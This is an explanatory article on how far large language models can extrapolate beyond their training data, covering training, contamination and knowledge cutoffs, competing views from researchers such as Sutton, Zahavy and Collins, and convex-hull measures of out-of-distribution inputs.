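# How far large language models can extrapolate beyond their training data

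## What it means to go beyond the training data

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time after training on a very large body of writing, most of it from the web. Much of what people ask is well covered in that writing, and the models are usually reliable on those questions. But people also ask for things nobody has written down, such as the melting point of a molecule no chemist has made, or a proof of a conjecture that has been open for a century. The question of extrapolation is whether a model can get those right, and how different a question can be from the training text before the answers go wrong.

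Long before language models, statisticians warned that a curve fitted to data is fairly safe to use between the data points but risky to use beyond them. Much of what people hope for from AI in science, and some of what they fear, depends on whether the same warning applies to language models.

### Predicting the next token

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words, from a fixed vocabulary that usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The probability of token i, with score zᵢ, is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. After the words "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over the other tokens.

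In training, the text already contains the correct continuation. For each position in a passage, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next and computes a penalty of −log p. The penalty is zero if p was 1, about 0.7 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, slightly to reduce the penalty. The average penalty is the cross-entropy, and *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) describes minimizing it as the typical way to train a language model.

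The penalty depends only on predictions about the training text. Two networks that predict that text equally well get the same penalty, even if their predictions about other kinds of text differ completely.

### The training distribution and its support

The training distribution is the range of examples developers train a model on, and how often each kind occurs. Outsiders can only guess at it for most models. Olmo 3 is an exception because the Allen Institute for AI published the data along with the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists a main training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.89% from program code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

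Those shares result from many decisions, so a training distribution is not a neutral sample of human writing. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion after removing spam, duplicates and pages without English text. It then used only part of what remained, but repeated the code. A pool of 137 billion tokens of code fills 409 billion tokens of the mix, so the model was trained on a typical piece of code about three times.

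*Top-b* (2026) defines the support of a probability distribution as the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. For training data, the support is the set of examples that the training distribution could produce, however rarely. Finnish lies within the support of Olmo 3's training data, though with very low probability, because a Finnish verse quoted on an English web page can pass the language filter. A language invented next year would lie outside the support.

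Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a looser term for any examples that come from a different distribution than the training data, whether or not they fall outside the support. An exam written entirely in Finnish would be out-of-distribution for Olmo 3 but still inside its support. The model might get poor marks only because it had seen too little Finnish.

### Learning from the prompt and from further training

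Pretraining is the long first run of next-token prediction. Afterwards, a model can learn a task without further training, from instructions or examples in the prompt, the text that a user gives it. This is called in-context learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a translation prompt that pairs a few Chinese words with their English equivalents and ends with a Chinese word alone, and the model continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, named the variants. A zero-shot prompt holds only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt typically adds 10 to 100. The weights stay frozen throughout, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and most models have no other long-term memory to edit, so a new conversation starts from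 the same network as the last.

Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on chosen examples. A developer who wanted better translations would collect thousands of sentence pairs and train the model on them using the same process as in pretraining. The pairs then become part of the training data, which may now cover a task it didn't cover before. Developers have also blurred the line between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a "midtraining" stage of hundreds of billions of tokens that several leading coding models go through between the two. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, and the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. The training data of such a model includes the data from every stage.

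Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions for the model to copy. A program scores the model's own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, developers supply problems and a way to check answers. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and the checker gives 1 to those with the right answer and 0 to the rest. Because the model writes its own solutions, it may use a method that appears nowhere in the earlier data. But if every attempt at a problem fails, training has no success on that problem to reinforce.

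### Why "something new" is too easy a test

A language model can trivially generate text that was not in its training data. The softmax gives every token some probability at every step, because the exponential of any finite number is greater than zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it, so every text that fits within the model's length limit has some chance of appearing. This includes correct proofs of theorems that nobody has proved. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) make this point in *The Invisible Leash?*, but add that many correct answers are still "effectively invisible" because they are too improbable to turn up in any realistic number of attempts.

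A program that picks tokens at random has the same property. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular sentence of 20 tokens is 1 in 10^100. Nearly everything it writes is new, and nearly all of it is rubbish. (In everyday use, language models often lack even the formal guarantee, since the software that picks the next token may first discard the unlikely ones. The rule in *Top-b* drops every token whose probability falls below an adjustable fraction of the leading token's.)

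The important question is therefore how likely correct new outputs are. A right answer can usually be worded in many ways, so the relevant measure is the total probability of all correct outputs, which is the chance s that a single attempt succeeds. Success is possible whether s is 0.3 or 10^−30, but the model is a useful tool only in the first case.

Repeated attempts help little when each one is very unlikely to succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, the chance that at least one of k succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^k. For 100 attempts, that chance is 63% if s is one in a hundred, but only 0.01% if s is one in a million. Researchers report such results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. A high pass@k is impressive only where lucky guesses are rare. On questions with four options, for example, pure guessing reaches a pass@16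 of 99%.

### Near and far: the sine example

An output can be new and correct but still very close to the training data. An example from school mathematics shows why the distance matters.

Suppose a model is trained on points from y = sin x, with x in radians and between 0 and 0.5. Interpolation means answering correctly for cases that lie among the training examples, such as x = 0.27, even if that exact value never occurred. Extrapolation means answering correctly for cases that lie outside them by a stated measure, which here is naturally the distance to the nearest training point. The point x = 0.6 is near-boundary, because it is only 0.1 past the edge of the data. The point x = 3 is far out-of-distribution, because it is 2.5 past the edge, five times the width of the training range. Far cases often need a structure, rule or scale that the data lack. In this example, the curve only rises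 between 0 and 0.5, but by x = 3 it has peaked and fallen almost to zero.

Suppose one model has learned the rule y = x and another has learned the sine function. On the training range, the first model's output is never more than 4.3% off. Outside that range, its error grows. At x = 0.6 it gives 0.6 instead of 0.565, an error of 6%, which is small enough to pass a lenient test. At x = 3 it gives 3 instead of 0.14, more than twenty times too much. The model that learned the sine function is right at both points.

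Success at 0.6 therefore cannot show which of the two rules a model has learned. One might reply that the grader should be stricter, and a stricter grader would indeed catch the straight line. But other wrong rules fit better. Mathematicians approximate the sine near zero by adding terms to the line, and each added term brings the imitation closer:

| Rule the model learned | Answer at x = 0.5 (edge of the data) | Answer at x = 0.6 | Answer at x = 3 |
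|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 0.5000 | 0.6000 | 3.00 |
| y = x − x³/6 | 0.4792 | 0.5640 | −1.50 |
| y = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 | 0.4794 | 0.5646 | 0.53 |
| y = sin x | 0.4794 | 0.5646 | 0.14 |

The third rule matches the sine to four decimal places both at the edge of the data and just past it, but at x = 3 its value is almost four times too high. Requiring a closer match at 0.6 eliminates some wrong rules but always leaves others. Testing further from the data distinguishes wrong rules from the sine much faster. Even there, one correct value proves little because a wrong curve can cross the right one by accident, so a convincing test needs several distant points.

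Researchers have also tested neural networks on the sine function. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) found that standard networks do not continue the wave beyond the range of their training data. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) got a network to continue it by encoding the input numbers in binary.

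Text has no numerical axis on which to mark where the training data ends. Images don't either, so people who build detectors for unfamiliar images go by resemblance. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), for example, gives "dog" and "wolf" as a pair of near categories. Researchers dispute what should count as outside the training data for language models trained on much of the web, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) calls a truly out-of-distribution test set hard to define.

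### Contamination and knowledge cutoffs

In the sine example, we know where the training points are. If the pair (3, 0.14) had slipped into the data unnoticed, the model could answer correctly at x = 3 from memory, whatever rule it had learned for the rest. This is an example of contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data.

Developers try to filter test examples out of the training data. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for instance, removed from one training stage every document that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive units of text) with any test example. Such a filter catches copies but can miss a paraphrase or a translation. Outsiders can rarely check for overlap themselves. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 41 model releases. Only three gave an adequate breakdown of the training data by domain, and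 none met the standard for disclosing overlap between training and test data.

The knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered a model's training data, offers another check. Anthropic gives June 2026 for its model Claude Fable 5.1, so that model cannot have memorized a problem that first appeared in July, although it may have seen a very similar older problem. Anthropic's *models overview* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" separately from the date on which the training data end. For one model, these dates are August 2025 and January 2026. The later date matters for a test of extrapolation. A model with access to web search can read newer pages regardless of its cutoff.

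## Three views of how far language models can go

Outsiders can rarely check what a model's training data cover, so much of the argument about extrapolation is based on how the models work. Researchers draw very different conclusions from the same training process. Some argue that a model can only blend its training examples, and so fails on cases beyond them. Others think it can handle cases slightly beyond them, as long as the answer resembles known cases or combines known parts. A third group expects training on varied text to produce general rules that work as well far from the training data as within it.

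In the sine example, a table of stored values would fail just past the edge of the data, the three-term polynomial would fail further out, and the sine function would not fail at all. Researchers disagree about which of these a language model resembles, and for which kinds of task.

### A hard limit at the edge of the data

Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026) give the most explicit definition of a hard limit in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They call what a model has to work with after training its Past Information Boundary. This consists of the latest date in the training data (t_p), the support of the training distribution, and all the conditional probabilities the model has learned for which tokens follow which contexts. In their view, whatever a model writes recombines or interpolates patterns inside this boundary.

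They then describe a task by its input, the output it requires, and the laws that the output must obey. A task lies beyond the Novelty Horizon, and the model cannot do it reliably, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The answer falls outside the convex hull of the training support, which is roughly the region that blends of training examples can reach.
- The task depends on cause-and-effect relations that the learned correlations do not contain.
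- The task concerns events, theories or measurements that first became available after t_p.

Measuring a resistor with two noisy meters illustrates the causal condition. Suppose a current of 0.25 amperes flows through a 10-ohm resistor. By Ohm's law, the voltage is 2.5 volts. Two meters, each with its own small error, might show 0.251 amperes and 2.497 volts. Dividing the voltage by the current gives 9.95 ohms, and repeated readings scatter around 10. A model that has learned Ohm's law only as a formula may invent one reading and calculate the other from it, so the ratio is exactly 10 every time, which is too consistent for real measurements. Kimuya and colleagues report this fault in data that a language model produced for a short-circuit experiment.

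They predict that performance should decline gently as tasks approach the horizon and collapse beyond it. New training data can move the horizon outward, but they argue that no increase in model size, data or prompting skill lets a model reach past it. That would take a different kind of system, such as one with a causal model of the world or access to a physics simulator.

The definition assumes its conclusion. Kimuya and colleagues treat "meets one of the conditions" and "cannot reliably do the task" as equivalent. They justify the convex-hull condition by saying that a language model is a statistical interpolator, which is the point in dispute. If an ordinary model succeeded on a task that looked far from its training data, they could reply that the task must have been inside the hull after all. Only an independent way of measuring the hull could show whether it was.

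The condition about dates also covers two different situations. Nobody disputes that a model cannot know from its training who won an election held after its data end. But a proof that someone finds next year may follow from axioms written down a century ago, so its date alone does not put it beyond a model's reach. *The Novelty Horizon* is unclear about this distinction, because it starts with all theories that appear after t_p, then narrows to cases where the future departs from past patterns.

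Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, bases his argument for a limit on how discovery works rather than on geometry. In a talk summarized in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he broke discovery into producing different options (variation), testing them (evaluation) and keeping the ones that work (selective retention). A generative model produces plenty of options, but Sutton argues that it cannot tell which of the new ones are good. He illustrates this with an old joke about a paper that is both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good.

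Suppose a model writes a correct proof of an open conjecture about once in a million attempts. A proof checker can find that proof, which would otherwise go unnoticed among the failed attempts.

Sutton's limit applies only to what he calls ordinary generative AI, which does not evaluate its output as it runs. He counts AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems, and Claude Code, a coding agent, among the systems capable of true discovery, because a proof checker or a software test can evaluate their output. Claude Code is a language model working with tools, so the limit depends less on the network than on what people connect it to. The Decoder notes that it is still unclear how far such evaluation works beyond games, programming and other tasks with clear tests.

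A checker can only judge an idea once someone has proposed it. Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot do the proposing. He relies on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction starts from the rule that rain makes streets wet and the fact that it rained, and concludes that the street is wet. Induction starts from many rainy nights and wet streets, and concludes that rain makes streets wet. Abduction starts from a wet street and guesses that it rained. The guess may be wrong, since a burst pipe also wets the street. *Charles Sanders Peirce and the Abduction of Einstein* (2016) describes abduction as finding a hypothesis that would make a surprising observation unsurprising.

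Zahavy grants that language models have mastered induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction, but he argues that these are not enough. His example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. He argues that induction could not have produced it because almost nothing was wrong with the existing data. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to acceleration matches the strength of gravity's pull on it, as Newton's theory assumed. The only known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its prediction error would have had an error close to zero, so training would have done little to push it towards a new theory.

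Deduction could not have started the theory either, because deduction needs premises. Zahavy thinks a modern model given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive his equations, and might even avoid some of his mistakes. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but abandoned them because of a false assumption, and Einstein took two more years to correct the mistake. Zahavy expects that current systems could in principle find such an error by trying different subsets of the assumptions.

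Zahavy thinks a language model could not have found the equivalence principle, which treats the local effects of gravity and acceleration as the same. Einstein reached it by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity. In Zahavy's account, Einstein drew on the physical sensation of falling, which a model that has only read about falling does not have. Zahavy proposes that developers give AI systems simulated worlds to act in, where a system could cut an elevator's cable and observe what happens.

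One might object that good theories are compact, so a program that looks for the shortest description of the facts could merge gravity and acceleration. Zahavy replies that general relativity looked simple only once it was finished. Einstein first had to bring in curved geometry and work through several wrong equations. A program that preferred short descriptions might have kept Newton's theory and added the hypothetical planet Vulcan.

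Several replies question whether new ideas require bodily experience. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) gives the example of Max Planck, who was responding to a formal contradiction, not a bodily experience, when he introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) describes four routes to new ideas in mathematics and argues that they do not appear to be a single ability. Zahavy restricts his proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, but he holds that mathematics needs its own kind of jump. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debated, because laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses generated by AI systems such as Co-Scientist.

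Part of the disagreement comes from the word "jump". *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides a jump into four steps and tests the first two. A model has to drop its default answer when the stated constraints rule it out, then construct the correct alternative. Several models did both. But the researchers supplied the constraints, and much of Einstein's achievement was to work out what the constraints should be.

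Language models can already do abduction in the everyday sense. A chatbot does it when it traces a program's crash to a missing file. Zahavy's claim that they lack abduction is more plausible for explanations that nobody has yet put into words. He writes that Einstein faced "a silence in the space of language".

The sociologist of science Harry Collins also places the limit at the frontier of science, where scientists are still deciding what to look for and what counts as a result. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he contrasts the frontier with closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, as in chess, protein folding and mathematical problem-solving. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces that humans cannot. His example of the difference is BACON, a 1980s program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws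 of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in data that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations mattered.

Collins thinks this ability belongs to groups, not individual brains. English exists because a society speaks it, and no single speaker controls how it develops. A scientific specialty likewise has its own language, which its members extend together when they meet something unforeseen. A language model imitates the group's language from the outside, using what the members have written.

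Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that the written record leaves out much of what experts know. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. The paper had clear figures and well-explained equations, and one physicist called it professionally done. The group still decided not to pursue it, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and they recognized a type of argument that their field had stopped taking seriously. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn such judgments mostly by talking within closed groups, so a model trained on text is weakest on the newest knowledge.

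Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so fully on methods that progress means solving large numbers of set puzzles, and machines can contribute a great deal. The problem with their position is how they explain improvement. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a variant of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show. About a year later, language models were solving it. Collins and Thorne attribute the change to new writing about the variant or to corrections by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They may well be right about a puzzle that people discussed online, but the same explanation could be given for almost any success, unless the problem is too new for anyone to have written about it.

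These arguments reach the same conclusion but support each other less than one might expect. If a model proved an old conjecture with the help of a proof checker, and the proof lay outside the convex hull, this would be a serious problem for Kimuya and colleagues' argument. But Sutton could call the proof a real discovery by a system with an evaluator, Zahavy could class it as deduction, and Collins could class it as work in a closed space.

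### A short reach past the edge

Critics have called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they only repeat likely sequences of words. Some enthusiasts think the models are capable of advanced reasoning. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) rejects both descriptions and proposes "context-directed extrapolation". In this view, a model learns patterns during training, and the prompt determines which patterns it extends and in what direction.

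They illustrate this with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". In ordinary text the most likely next token is 11, so a model that only parroted its training data would answer 11. A language model answers 12, because the two examples show that the task is to add the numbers and then add one more. But the model didn't need to invent much, since addition is common in its training data and the task is only a small change to it.

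The same process accounts for errors. If the prompt fails to bring up the relevant patterns, or the training data lack them, the model extends whatever patterns it has and produces fluent but false text. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues therefore expect success to depend on how well the training data cover material close to the task. They cite tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved at most 35.6% of problems that involved planning how to stack colored blocks. When the testers replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes but kept the structure of the problems, GPT-4 solved none without a worked example. These scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026, but they show that a task can be far from the training data because of its vocabulary alone.

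Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues think that language models can understand a category but can't apply it to something new. In their view, a model can explain what a verb is and recognize familiar ones, like a student who has learned about parts of speech, but it can't work out which words behave like verbs in an undocumented language, as a linguist studying one has to.

The view that language models can go only a short way beyond their training data is stronger when that short way includes combinations of known parts. Suppose a field has 1,000 known techniques. They form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and researchers have tried only a small share of these. No human knows all the techniques, but a language model may have read about every one. A model could then find a result that people have missed for decades by combining published techniques, which would advance science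 a lot even though the model stayed close to its training data.

This view differs most clearly from the Novelty Horizon on combinations. Textbooks describe resistors, diodes and sensor noise separately. Kimuya and colleagues combine them in their short-circuit experiment, which they place outside the hull because no blend of the separate descriptions reproduces it. Someone who believes in a short reach would expect a capable model to put the parts together, at least approximately.

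Long combinations should still fail more often than short ones. Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. It completes 5 steps without error 77% of the time, 20 steps 36% of the time, and 100 steps 0.6% of the time. The success rate falls gradually with length until it is too low to be useful.

By the same arithmetic, if a checker catches every error and the model gets a second try at each failed step, the chance of passing a step rises from 95% to 99.75%. The model then completes 100 steps 78% of the time. How far a model can go would therefore depend partly on whether anyone can verify the steps, which fits Sutton's emphasis on evaluation.

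The short-reach view is hard to refute because "close" can be defined so loosely. After a model succeeds, one can nearly always find something in its training data that resembles the answer. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues argue that a test for genuine application must first rule out both memory and extrapolation guided by the prompt. This is reasonable, but it leaves very few successes that could count against their view. Researchers can make the view testable by fixing a measure of distance from the training data before they see the model's answers.

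### General rules with no edge

Addition also helps explain the more optimistic view. There are 10,000 ways to pair two numbers from 0 to 99, so a network could store all the sums. For numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10²⁰ pairs. Even if every one of the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main training mix were a different sum, they would cover less than one pair in ten million. A network that adds such numbers reliably must therefore have learned some way of calculating the answers instead of looking them up.

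The addition method taught in school, adding column by column and carrying, requires only a small table of single-digit sums but works for numbers of any length. As the training examples become more varied, memorized cases predict them less well and a shared rule predicts them better, because the rule reduces the model's error on thousands of examples at once. People who expect language models to generalize widely think the same happens with grammar, logic, program code and the behavior of physical objects, all of which recur throughout the training text.

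The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this to Sutton in a 2025 interview, suggesting that a language model would have to build a model of the world to emulate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed, arguing that mimicking what people say is not the same as modeling the world they talk about. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber offers a more ambitious version of the idea, in which scientific discovery is a search for a short program that explains the observations. Zahavy, who opposes this theory, describes it as the prevailing view among AI researchers.

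Variety in the training data makes rules better predictors than stored cases, but it doesn't guarantee that a model learns the right rule. A procedure that adds correctly up to ten digits and fails at eleven gets the same penalty on ten-digit sums as the school method. Expecting a model to learn the general method means assuming that training favors simpler rules over more limited ones. Zahavy cites a 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues as evidence against taking this for granted. The paper found that models often fit their data while misrepresenting its underlying structure.

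Another argument that language models can extrapolate far comes from the machine-learning researcher François Fleuret, who has replied to critics that the models learn the density, or probability distribution, of people who had new ideas. To predict a scientific paper that announced a discovery well from the text that came before it, a model would have to do some of the work that the paper's author did. By this reasoning, a perfect imitator of scientists would produce new ideas about as often as scientists do, and would not be limited to the ideas they have already had.

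This is a good answer to the claim that imitation can only repeat. It also partly answers Sutton, because scientists judge ideas as well as proposing them, and the training text includes their criticisms and corrections. Collins's objection is harder to answer. A published paper presents the finished idea but usually omits the conversations and abandoned attempts that produced it, so a model might learn to write like someone who has made a discovery without learning how to make one. Also, no real model is a perfect imitator, and new ideas that turn out to be right are a small part of what people write.

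Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a 2023 interview, he asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why language models knew so much about so many fields but had not connected ideas across them to make discoveries. He now reports that they do this in mathematics on a large scale.

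The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel responds that AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, without that ability. The two claims are compatible, because Ord is talking about which questions a model can pose and Patel about how far it can get with questions that people have already posed. Patel also argues that AI research is mostly work on questions already posed, because developers care whether a new method improves a model and don't need a deep theory of why it does.

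Patel expects AI to go very far, but his explanation of the mathematical results is close to the short-reach view. He attributes them to great persistence and a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighboring fields. If he is right, a model can reach results that seemed very far from anything in its training data through many short steps with reliable checking, without needing the kind of jump Einstein made.

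Patel bases his case for broader generality on methods that spread beyond their original use. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he notes that researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, and it later proved very good at generating images. Reasoning models started with high-school mathematics and simple programming and are now useful in many domains. These examples show that a training method can carry over from one field to another, but not that a single trained model can carry a rule beyond its own data. Patel himself calls GPT-6 a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's work.

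He also suggests a test that Zahavy might accept, which is to see how quickly an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. It would be very hard to attribute success to memory or to closeness to known cases. Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because far less text survives from before 1700 than developers now use to train a model.

### Where the predictions differ

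Researchers can test much of this disagreement with less ambitious experiments. They can make test cases less like the training data in measured steps and see whether accuracy falls suddenly, gradually or not at all. They can also ask a model for new combinations of familiar parts, give it examples of an unfamiliar function in the prompt, or compare it before and after further training.

Sutton, Zahavy and Collins would put less weight on distance from the training data. If Sutton is right, the same model should do much better with a way to evaluate its output than without one. Zahavy expects models to fail at tasks that require new premises, and Collins expects them to fail where experts have not yet agreed on what counts as a result. The hard-limit column below therefore follows the Novelty Horizon, which makes the clearest predictions about distance.

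| Question | Hard limit | Short reach | General rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to accuracy as cases move away from the data? | It collapses beyond the edge | It falls gradually | It holds up wherever the learned rule applies |
| Can a model combine known parts in a new way? | Only if the result stays inside the convex hull | Yes, but less reliably as the number of steps grows | Yes, even in long combinations |
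| What can examples in a prompt do? | Draw on patterns inside the boundary | Select and adjust a pattern the model already has | Teach a function the model has not met |
| What does further training do? | It may move the edge, but the model still cannot cross it | It mostly makes existing abilities more reliable | It can produce new abilities that carry beyond the added examples |

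## How to tell whether a task lies outside the training data

A model's success on a task is evidence for or against these views only if we know how far the task is from the training data. Kimuya and colleagues define the boundary as the convex hull of the training data. This definition works well in theory when each case is described by two or three numbers, but fails for the kind of data that neural networks use.

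### The convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them all. It consists of every weighted average of the points, where the weights are zero or positive and add up to 1. For points on a line, the hull is the segment from the smallest to the largest. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a new case falls inside the hull of its training data and extrapolates when the case falls outside.

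*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data. A dimension is one of the numbers that describe a sample, so a gray image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions.

The more dimensions the data has, the more likely a new sample is to fall outside the range of earlier samples on at least one of them. Given 1,000 independent samples with a single coordinate, a new sample is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,001. It falls outside the range of the others only if it is the smallest or the largest, so it lies within the range with probability 999/1001, or about 99.8%. If every sample instead has 1,000 independent coordinates, the probability that the new one lies within the range on all of them is (999/1001)^1000, or about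 13.5%.

These ranges form a box, and the hull is only part of it. In this example the hull has no volume, because 1,000 points in 1,000 dimensions can't enclose any, just as two points on a sheet of paper define a line but no area. If the coordinates vary continuously, the chance that a new sample lands in the hull is zero. A million samples would make the box large enough to contain a new one 99.8% of the time, but the new sample would still almost never land in the hull.

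Balestriero and colleagues state a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the existing points if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d of them, and outside it if there are fewer. At d = 100 the threshold is about 10^13 points. A dataset of that size is feasible, since Olmo 3's main training mix has more than half that many tokens.

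However, the theorem misstates the older result it cites, which is about when any one of the points first falls inside the hull of the others. That takes far fewer points than it takes for a new point to fall inside, because any of the existing points can be the one inside. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou, 2020) gives the threshold for a new point as roughly d^(d/2), which is 10^100 at d = 100. For points spread evenly through a cube, the threshold is about 2.14^d, or 10^33 at d = 100.

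A bound that Sidorov (2018) uses in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer* confirms that 10^13 points are far too few. The hull is covered by smaller balls, one for each data point, with a diameter that runs from the center of the big ball to that point. Each smaller ball has at most half the big ball's radius, and so at most 1/2^d of its volume. In 100 dimensions, 10^13 of them fill less than one part in 10^17 of the big ball. The corrected theorem makes Balestriero and colleagues' case much stronger.

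Test photographs can fall mostly outside the hull of the training photographs, even though real data are not spread evenly and a photograph's pixels are closely related. Balestriero and colleagues ran images through a trained network, picked 10, 20 or 30 of the 512 numbers it computes for each image, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images. For ImageNet, with a million training photographs, the share was 90% with 10 numbers, 26% with 20 and 1% with 30. Networks classify such images very well even when they lie outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a model will generalize.

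### Distance instead of membership

Being outside the hull could still matter if some cases are much farther out than others. Earlier in 2021, Yousefzadeh had measured these distances for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*. For each test image, he computed the distance to the closest weighted average of training images. All the test images were outside the hull, but the farthest was about 3,500 units away, while the hull was 13,621 units across. When he shuffled the pixels of all the images, the distances became orders of magnitude larger.

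Yousefzadeh therefore separates moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from extrapolation beyond that scope. Classifying a new photograph of a cat is moderate extrapolation. A handwritten digit is beyond the scope of CIFAR-10, and a network trained on that dataset may confidently label the digit a cat.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes the claim that networks extrapolate even moderately. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, he studied small image classifiers whose last layer before the output produces 128 numbers. He trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress those numbers into a few and then reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

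This is consistent with the earlier measurements, which used uncompressed layers. Yousefzadeh found that every test image fell outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer, and Bonnasse-Gahot accepts that this happens in high-dimensional layers. They disagree about which space to use. A curve in a high-dimensional space has only one dimension when measured along its length, but its hull can have many.

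With 16 numbers instead of eight, about half of Bonnasse-Gahot's test images were inside the hull, so he could compare the two halves. Hull membership did not reliably predict whether the network classified an image correctly, and distance to the nearest training image predicted this much better. The network was more likely to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, and it usually classified images just outside the hull correctly.

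### What this means for limits based on the hull

The sine example shows how badly the hull can fit a simple rule. Suppose the training points are at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. On the x-axis alone, x = 0.27 is inside the hull. But Kimuya and colleagues take the hull of inputs and outputs together, which here is a thin sliver just under the sine curve. At x = 0.27, this hull contains outputs from 0.2589 to 0.2665. The correct output is 0.2667, so every answer inside the hull is wrong.

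Kimuya and colleagues would probably count this case as within the training support, because they extend the support to its "immediate neighbourhood". But their limit then depends on a distance they don't specify.

For text, the convex hull test requires only "an appropriate vector space", for example one built from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents tokens. Whether a text falls outside the hull of the training data depends on which space is chosen. If each point is a single token, nothing a model writes is outside, because its tokens all occur in the training data, but if each point is a whole sentence, almost everything new can be outside. The simplest coding gives every token in the vocabulary its own coordinate at each position in the sentence, set to 1 if the token is there and 0 if it isn't. An average of different sentences then contains fractions, so no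 sentence is an average of others. Every sentence that is not in the training data word for word therefore lies outside the hull, including ordinary ones that models write all the time.

So we can't treat the hull as a hard limit unless someone specifies the space and shows that accuracy collapses at the hull's boundary. Networks routinely succeed outside the hull in the spaces where researchers have measured it directly. This objection doesn't affect the other two conditions for the Novelty Horizon, about causes and dates, because they don't use the hull.

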